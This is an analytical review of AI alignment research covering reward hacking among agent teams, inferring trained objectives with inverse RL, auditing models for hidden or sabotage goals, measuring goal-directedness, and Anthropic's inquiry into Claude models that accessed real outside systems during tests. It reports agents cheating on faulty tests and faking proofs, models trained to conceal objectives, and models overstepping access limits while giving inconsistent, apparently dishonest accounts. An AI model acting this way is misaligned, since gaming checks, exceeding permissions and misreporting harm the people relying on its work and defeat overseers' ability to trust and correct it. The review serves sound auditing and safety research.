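Bad behaviour that spreads through a group can look like a goal of the group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The table shows results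 for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| The agent's situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| In a team, after an AI reviewer had judged the cheat (nearly always rejecting it) | 34% |

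In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Imitation and permission seem enough to explain this. Lone agents cheated much more often when told how acceptance worked, although they had no group to benefit. A rejected cheat still spread somewhat, perhaps because it showed other agents how to pass the test. Even seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. In each case, individual agents were responding to what they had read.

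A group goal should also persist from one problem to the next. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, though that problem may have been less tempting. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

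None of this rules out a group goal, because Vaid didn't vary what would benefit the group. An experiment could do so by letting the whole team pass as soon as any member's code passed. A team pursuing a common goal would then need only one cheat, whereas imitators would go on copying. Until someone runs such an experiment, Moen's principle of parsimony favours imitation. One of the models Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test instead of imitating in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

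A swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents shows how misleading a group's total output can be. The agents were proving mathematical theorems and shared a library of accepted proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent redefined a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The platform added its fake proofs to the library, where other agents found them. tbreak reports that the swarm had solved 37 problems honestly and then faked solutions to the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents resisted, for example by auditing the fakes and warning others, so the results alone don't show that the swarm as a whole had decided to cheat. A group can have goals of its own even when some members dissent. A company with whistleblowers can, but usually because it has some way of settling what it will do, whereas this swarm's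 dissenters had no means of stopping the cheats.

Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by others on a message board. The foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this problem, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

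### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI alignment research lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as a company and its departments. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two companies. Social choice theory goes from the members up to the group, but it produces a decision or a contract. Kulveit wants a theory that treats the group as the same type of object as its members, with its own beliefs and goals. Some of those goals can be about the members, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal.

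A reader's review of Kulveit's post sketches a small piece of such a theory, in which an action shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the single best choice. In a game where two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, either may have a good reason to toss if she thinks the other will anticipate her choice. The pair, treated as one agent, can't have such a reason, because it controls both choices and tossing only mixes results it could have chosen outright. Two players who both toss therefore show intent individually but not as a pair.

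In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult whose members want what the cult wants. Comparing their utility functions with the cult's would reveal no conflict, yet the members seem to have lost some of their own agency to it. In a family that works well, the members and the family can both gain. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework partly meets Kulveit's demand because it describes the group and its members as the same kind of object. But it wouldn't distinguish the cult from the family if modelling each as a single decision-maker predicted their behaviour equally well.

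Kulveit offers two main reasons why alignment needs the theory. One is that AI systems receive conflicting wishes from developers, users and governments, so almost anything they do will satisfy somebody. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, the exchange embarrassed Microsoft but gave the journalist a famous story. The other is that companies and states treat people well partly because they rely on people to do their thinking. If they gradually hand that thinking to AI, they could keep pursuing their aims with less reason to care about the people in them.

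The second reason supports the proposal better than the first. Conflicting instructions are a problem whether or not the people who give them form a larger agent, and ordinary theories of bargaining and voting already address some of that problem. The worry about companies and states depends on the organisation itself having aims that persist as its members lose influence. That worry would be hard to state in a theory that recognises only individual people as agents.

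## Recovering the trained objective of a language model

A language model is easier to study than an organisation in one respect, because its developers have often trained it towards an explicit reward, while an organisation may never have written down its aims. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

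Researchers can have a reward model without knowing what it rewards. It is a large neural network, and it may give high scores to long or flattering replies because people tended to prefer them. Several research groups have therefore proposed treating a trained model's replies as demonstrations and using IRL to compute a reward that would explain them.

### One prompt and two replies

Most of this work treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, after which the episode ends. This is simpler than treating each word as an action. The observer gives the same prompt to the versions of the model from before and after RLHF, and compares their replies. The observer would learn little about the reward from the trained model's replies alone, because most of what it writes, such as its grammar and facts, comes from earlier training.

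Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, derive the reward from this comparison. If RLHF has found the best policy, given the penalty, then

P_after(reply|prompt) ∝ P_before(reply|prompt) × exp(βR(prompt, reply))

This is the Boltzmann rule with the old model's probabilities as a starting point, and a weaker penalty means a larger β. Suppose a model has to complete "The waiter was" with one of two words. Before RLHF, it writes "kind" 60% of the time and "rude" 40%. Afterwards, it writes "kind" 90% of the time and "rude" 10%. The odds of "kind" have risen from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, so β times the difference in reward between the two words is log 6, or about 1.8.

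An observer who can only sample replies can get the same answer. If one model wrote "kind" and the other "rude", the probability that the trained model wrote "kind" is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 86%. Those odds are also 6 to 1. In general,

P(the trained model wrote a and the old one b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(a) − R(b)]))

The observer can therefore fit R by learning to guess which model wrote which reply.

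In theory, this determines the reward much more precisely than watching the cat choose between rooms. There are no later steps over which bonuses and penalties could cancel, so only the scale and a constant for each prompt remain unknown. In practice, the observer sees a tiny fraction of possible replies and has to assume that similar replies have similar rewards. The comparison also leaves out whatever the two models have in common. If the old model already flattered its users and RLHF didn't change this habit, the inferred reward won't include flattery, even though the trained model still flatters.

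### Toxicity in two small models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have about 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the reward they recovered with a known one. They then fitted a linear reward to the original model's internal representations of text, using a maximum-margin method that penalised the reward more heavily when it scored toxic text above harmless text. They drew the data from 2,000 labelled comments and kept a quarter for testing. Each training batch contained 50 toxic and 50 harmless texts, which comes close to giving the method the distinction it was meant to find.

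The abstract of the revised version (2025) gives the accuracy of the inferred rewards as up to 85%, while the results give 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But an appendix shows that the smaller model's inferred reward recognised 99% of the harmless test comments and only half of the toxic ones, which would make it 75% accurate on a balanced test.

Each of the 60 passes through the data produced a different reward function. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some gave large bonuses to harmless text and others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because practitioners can pick the reward that suits their purpose. That is reasonable for someone training a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward shaped the existing one. Some of the variety may just be an added constant, which doesn't matter.

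In other runs, RLHF hardly changed how toxic the models were. The inferred reward for the smaller model was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, even though the developers had rewarded harmless text. IRL can recover a training objective only to the extent that training changed the model's behaviour.

### Learning from the pairs that don't fit

Several of the same researchers then tried to reduce the ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on "failures", pairs in which the inferred reward scores the old model's reply higher than the new model's, or only slightly lower. They add a correction to the reward to try to widen the gap between the two replies' scores.

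They prove that these extra requirements leave fewer possible reward functions, but any extra requirement does that, including a wrong one. In the waiter example, the trained model writes "rude" and the old model writes "kind" in 6% of all pairs. A reward function that scores "kind" higher ranks these pairs correctly, but the method counts them as failures and pushes the reward function towards "rude".

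The table shows maximum-entropy IRL results for Pythia-410M. The middle column gives the chance that the recovered reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one. The last column measures how far the recovered reward's scores are from the true reward's, after adjusting for scale and added constants, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites.

| How the method finds failures | Ranks good above bad | Distance from the true reward |
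|---|---|---|
| It treats all pairs alike | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| From toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| From its own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The paper describes the last version's reward as the most faithful, but its results contradict this. Although that version sorts texts best, its scores are the furthest from the truth. An auditor who doesn't know the objective has no labels, so they would have to use that version.

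The inferred rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues used them to retrain another small model, about 6% of its replies were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides the audit into three stages and uses Bayesian IRL so that the auditor can see how uncertain the inferred reward is.

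**Stage 1: the posterior.** The reward of a reply o is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal representations of the reply and θ is a list of unknown weights. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

Here o⁺ is the trained model's reply and o⁻ is the old model's. The formula is the same as in the waiter example, with α in place of β. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the researchers approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

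The second stage splits the pairs into five equal parts and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. It tracks the remaining ambiguity with the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks.

With Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this figure was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential updating. The difference is large because the figure adds up over all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representations, the typical weight's standard deviation fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80. The narrower posterior did not improve accuracy in identifying which reply came from the trained model (75%, against 76% with one round).

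It is also unclear whether updating in rounds caused the better result. Under exact Bayesian updating, using five batches in turn gives the same posterior as using all the data at once. So either sequential updating had more data than the single round, or the approximation behaved differently, perhaps because the researchers ran 3,000 optimisation steps in every round. The paper doesn't report how much data the single round used.

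The second stage also checks where the inferred reward is uncertain. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished replies to these prompts from ordinary ones fairly well, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. But this follows largely from algebra, because the variance of a linear reward is

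Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. The researchers had shifted each feature so that its average was zero, so this sum grows as a text becomes more unusual, whatever the true reward is. A high variance is a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar. A low one is not evidence that the reward is right.

In the third stage, the researchers retrained the old model using the average inferred reward in place of the true one. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model replied with fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not toxic but don't answer anything. With the rewards from later rounds, its replies were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

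Retraining is the most convincing part of the audit because it can expose a reward that fits the recorded pairs but fails once a model optimises it. It still can't identify the true reward, since any reward that leads to the same replies would pass.

Bou and colleagues also tried the method on helpfulness, where the inferred reward picked out the trained model's reply with an accuracy of 0.725 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.729 for a model eight times as large. These accuracies shouldn't be judged against a perfect score, because even the true reward would be right about only 86% of the pairs that differ in the waiter example. The paper's claim that its probabilities are well calibrated is harder to assess, because the reported accuracy and error can't describe the same predictions. Each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.725 implies an average squared error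 of at least 0.069, but the paper reports 0.051.

### Confidence in the wrong family of rewards

The shrinking posterior shows increasing confidence about which linear reward fits best, but it would shrink in the same way if no linear reward were correct. Bou and colleagues nevertheless treat it as evidence that they are resolving the ambiguity in the reward.

Suppose developers reward replies for being close to 100 words long. The old model's replies are mostly between 20 and 100 words, and the trained model's are nearer to 100. An auditor who infers a reward with length as its only feature will conclude that longer replies are better. With a hundred times as many pairs, the standard deviation of the weight on length falls by a factor of about ten, so the auditor becomes far more certain of a false conclusion. A model trained on the inferred reward would then write 500-word replies, so Stage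 3 could reveal the mistake that went undetected in Stage 2.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that linear rewards over fixed features are too restrictive for complex behaviour. Beigi and colleagues use a more flexible model, a neural network with about 100 million parameters, which learns to pick the audited model's reply out of a set that also contains four from the old model. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, with five existing reward models as the hidden true rewards. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 84–88% of comparisons. When the researchers retrained the old model on an inferred reward, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the audited model's 46–49% of the time (50% would mean no preference).

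These are better results on larger models, but a neural network that imitates a reward model is about as hard to interpret as the original. Beigi and colleagues therefore break its scores down into contributions from simpler features, and look for contributions that are unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. This revealed features for padding and needless caveats, among others. The method requires roughly 100 to 500 such examples, so the auditor must already have some idea of what the hacking looks like.

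### Objectives in words

A list of objectives in plain English would be easier to check. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, produce one with a method called Obj-Disco. It uses versions of the model saved at several points during training, along with the reward model's scores for their replies:

1. Find the prompts where the objectives listed so far explain the scores worst.
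2. Show a language model how the replies to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Choose the description that most improves the prediction of the scores.
4. Keep it if several language models score replies in much the same way when given that description, and if the scores follow a regular trend over training.
5. Repeat, then give each objective a weight.

In one case, the reward model was supposed to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco's list included specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer replies (0.27). It also included more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08), which few people would have thought to put on a checklist.

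Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective of this kind in 59% of 34 trials. A language model that only proposed objectives from a sample of replies never found one, while checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44% of trials. Obj-Disco is therefore useful, but a single run could easily miss a misaligned objective.

Models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90% of the true reward earned by the original trained model. The list could still cover less than 90% of what matters, because the measure doesn't subtract what the model earned before training, and an objective with a weight of 0.08 could be missing without much effect on the total. People found the objectives hard to recognise. Participants who saw replies chosen to illustrate an objective picked that objective from four options 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

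Chen and colleagues solve a different problem from IRL, because they start with the reward scores. Their method helps a developer understand a reward model it already has. An outside auditor would normally have neither the scores nor the saved versions.

### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

The researchers in the toxicity studies knew what they were looking for and chose prompts likely to bring it out. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder task by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking separate teams to find it.

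*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version of this model based on Llama-3.3-70B. It learned in training to exploit fictional biases in reward models and never to admit this when asked. Because the biases are invented, an outsider has no reason to suspect a reply that exploits one. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 biases to uncover, and that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

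The task shows how an objective differs from a list of behaviours. An auditor might find a dozen odd habits and explain each with its own reward. But the single aim of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain all of them and also predict habits nobody has seen yet. An IRL method limited to features of the reply would have trouble representing that aim, because the aim concerns what the model has learned about reward models.

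Kocher and colleagues look for such habits by comparing the model's predictions on ordinary web text before and after training. A model trained on documents about baking may become slightly more likely to write "cake" even when the text is about something else. For each possible next word or word fragment, they subtract the old model's score from the new one's, then list the words and fragments whose scores training most often raised. Up to a constant, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities in the waiter example. In tests on models with planted biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases, though the auditor still has to work out what the words mean.

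*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| The agent's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22% |
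| Chat only | 36% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models were also trained more strongly not to confess. An objective that emerged by accident might be easier or harder to find than any of these planted behaviours.

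In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the auditing process that the AI company Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier test than the one Marks and colleagues set.

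None of the IRL studies tested a frontier model whose objective was unknown. They used open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had chosen the reward themselves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that used other methods to find the hidden goal in a challenge previously given to human teams, and that also helped audit Claude 4, then a frontier model. Auditing such a model doesn't test the method, because auditors can confirm each problem they find but can't count the ones they missed without a full account of the model's objective.

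## Inferring the goals and beliefs of AI agents from their actions

An observer has one action to explain when a language model answers a single question, but may have thousands when a model works on a task by using tools, reading the results and trying again. Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for a system that acts at random, so the observer needs some reason to think such an agent has a goal before inferring what the goal is.

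### Predicting behaviour better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, begin with Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They adapt maximum-entropy IRL to measure how much it helps. For a given utility function, their score is

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

P_β(a|s) is the probability that the Boltzmann rule assigns to the system's action, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. The score adds up over all the decisions in a task.

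In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best value of β, the model predicts the same 80% rate. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. These scores measure evidence. Going to the cheese in eight trials out of ten is about 7 times as likely under the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse as under coin tossing, and ten out of ten is about 1,000 times as likely.

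β is fitted to the behaviour, so doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, the algorithm searches for the utility function with the highest score. One test used a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Enlarging the region that counted as the goal lowered the optimal agent's score for its true reward, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

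The result also depends on which variables the utility function can include. If it can include the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, because it can be said to want to do exactly what it does. Dennett's lectern example raises the same problem, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

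### Using the abilities it has

An agent can also try hard and fail. If a weak chess program plays almost at random despite its best efforts, attributing a wish to win hardly improves our predictions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

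One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to measure one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's actual ones 17 cm. The model's score is then 2/3, because its towers are 2 cm taller than random ones, while the simulated towers are 3 cm taller.

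Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

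The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one puzzle. But a low score needn't mean that a model lacks goals. The score measures commitment to the goal in the prompt, and a competing goal can lower it as much as having no goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, and a goal of finishing quickly could lead a model to measure less.

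### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They first consider a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that it would be zero for every possible mouse, so it doesn't show that this mouse isn't after cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

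Their next case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every action then has the same utility, so the Boltzmann rule can predict only random choice and the formula gives zero. They think the result depends on whether we describe the mouse as affecting the outcome, but it is zero under either description.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The cliff experiment shows the problem, since the best-fitting goal was narrower than the real one. An experimenter can move the cheese or swap it for bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. As Bellot and colleagues showed, even unlimited data from one environment only partly determines what an agent will do in another.

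They also point out that agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to compute.

Some researchers also doubt that looking inside an agent is enough to infer its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that different networks can do the same task in different ways. It is weaker evidence against decoding a goal from the activity of one particular network, because a researcher can learn how that network represents things.

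Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. That seems right, but once the observer has chosen the variables and the possible goals, the fit can still be an objective fact, such as whether "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a coin toss. They say they are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism as one reason to combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the AI model.

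### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments show how hard it can be to interpret even a simple action. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Another version had a key but no door, yet the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

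The model may have taken the useless key because it wanted it, out of habit, or because it mistakenly thought it needed one. A strong desire for keys is unlikely, because the model left the useless key behind 83% of the time, even though the runs with a door show that it can reliably fetch one. It may have had a weak preference for keys that was rarely worth a detour. Habit is also plausible, because keys usually matter in games and the instructions explained what keys and doors do. The model may also have occasionally overlooked that there was no door.

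The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal and, in an open grid, about half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given object. That share can be higher if the object lies away from the goal. A better test offered two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This suggests some attraction to the key, but the model may simply favour one direction. Testing that requires measuring how often it takes the same route when there is no key.

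Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the key itself is the model's goal, the model should accept a short detour for it but not a long one, even after reading that there is no door. If the model mistakenly believes there is a door, that information should stop it from collecting the key. If it has a habit of collecting things called keys, giving the object an unfamiliar name should change its behaviour.

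### Dividing a bad move into two parts

Several of the same researchers then investigated whether the model's errors came from its beliefs, values or choice of action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. The probes gave a probability for each square the model might think it was in, and for whether it had the key and the door was open.

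They estimated its values with a one-step version of IRL. The value g(s) of a state is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and the weights are chosen to fit the model's own actions under

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βg(s′))

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The method compares only the immediate results of the four possible moves.

Combining the two estimates gives the regret of an action, which is the value lost compared with choosing the best action in each possible state. Suppose the probes give a 60% probability that the model is in square X and a 40% probability that it is in square Y, and the inferred values are as follows.

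| | Going up | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it is in X | 2 | 1 |
| Value if it is in Y | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the model knew which square it was in, it could always get 2. Going up gets it 1.2 on average, so its regret is 0.8. Going right would have averaged 1.4 given the model's belief, so 0.2 of the regret is the **belief–action gap**. The other 0.6 is the value of perfect information, which the model would lose even if it took the best action given its belief.

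The researchers compared the action that the model gave immediately with the one it gave after reasoning in writing.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe names the right square (new states) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Inferred values predict the action (new states) | 29.2% | 45.2% |

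Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The last two rows are reasons to be cautious. After reasoning, the inferred values mispredicted more than half of the model's actions in new states. If the formula got the model's values wrong, a wrong prediction can appear as a gap between belief and action even when the model did exactly what it valued most. The formula also infers the values from the same kind of actions used to measure the gap, so values that fit the actions better will tend to produce a smaller gap.

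The vaguer probes could shrink the gap too. Going right would have a gap of 1 if a probe gave a 100% probability that the model was in X, but no gap if the probabilities were split 60% to 40%, even with the same values. A vaguer probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model's belief was vaguer. The model could see the whole grid throughout, and it correctly answered every question the researchers asked about the walls around it in 15 states, while the probes made mistakes. The probes were applied to the last three tokens of reasoning, and the information may have been easier to find elsewhere.

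The split is therefore useful for organising hypotheses, but the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is weak evidence that reasoning closed a real gap. In a separate control experiment, the same method learned the moves of an optimal planner with 96% accuracy, compared with 45% for the model's own moves. This is better evidence that the model's activations contain information about good moves that its actions don't always reflect. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way but still walked into it.

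Experiments that altered the model's reasoning were more informative. The researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. This always changed the model's choice when it gave its eventual action a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. The written reasoning therefore strongly affects what the model does, but it may not fully explain why.

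### Utilities from stated choices

Researchers can ask a model to choose between outcomes instead of interpreting its movements. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single consistent utility function, and reports that they fit better as models become more capable. The paper presents this as evidence that language models develop value systems of their own, and proposes ways to study and control those value systems.

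This kind of consistency can be tested. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an AI model that chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C about 94% of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, it would fail this test. If its utilities also obey expected utility theory, an even chance of A or C should have a utility halfway between those of A and C.

Consistent answers don't by themselves show that a model has the real value system that *Utility Engineering* contrasts with "merely parroting opinions", because a model that imitated one sensible person's opinions would be consistent too. The wording of the questions and the order of the options could also affect the answers, as one added sentence affected the moves on the grid. A utility function fitted to answers is much better evidence about goals if it also predicts what the model does as an agent,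 especially when acting on the preference makes its assigned task harder.

### Mistaken or reckless

Anthropic had to infer the beliefs and goals of its own Claude models after they gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, as described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first thought that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, saying that it should not have relied only on the models' stated beliefs.

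The difficulty is the familiar one of inferring beliefs and values together. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that its actions affect real people, gives that harm a weight of h, and values finishing the task at b. It carries on if

p × h < b

A low p means the agent is convinced the setting is simulated, and a low h means it is reckless. Because either can produce the same actions, Anthropic's most useful experiments replayed parts of the incidents with different evidence about whether the systems were real.

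When Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, was given clearer signs at one decision point that the systems were real, the share of replays in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. If its actions had depended mainly on thinking the setting was fake, it should have gone ahead less often. But when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It apparently gave real harm some weight, but not enough to stop unless it was certain the system was real.

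Anthropic also found signs that the model's stated belief was biased. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies were answering a direct question and had no earlier context. Someone who has been told that there is no internet access has reason to doubt the first signs of it. If being told this leaves a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each sign is four times as likely if it is real, one sign raises the probability only to 4%. But five independent signs raise it to 91%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than five. It could keep its belief only by supposing that the simulation was good enough to produce them all.

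The investigators also interrupted the record at various points to question the model. Mythos 5 often admitted that its actions might have real effects around the time it chose its plan, but much less often later. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private, and in 13% otherwise. When the investigators followed up an admission by asking why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. At least some of these contradictory answers can't have been honest reports of its beliefs. Tools that translate its internal activations into words sometimes suggested that it represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because their output can be made up.

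Some of the behaviour looked more like the model continuing what it was already doing than making a decision. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The other models differed in ways that their actions alone would not have revealed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but usually said that it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged with the target (67%, against 69% without the evidence), while a notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%. It was mistaken about permission and reckless in not checking. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it recognised a real company. But it backed off in only 5.5%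 of replays from that point, so it was partly luck that it stopped. When Anthropic offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty soon after its original target had become unavailable, it always accepted, which is evidence against a wish to attack for its own sake.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved both biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. The replays are stronger evidence of recklessness than anything the models wrote, but they are limited because other language models classified most of the results, and a replay that begins partway through includes whatever the model had already done. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

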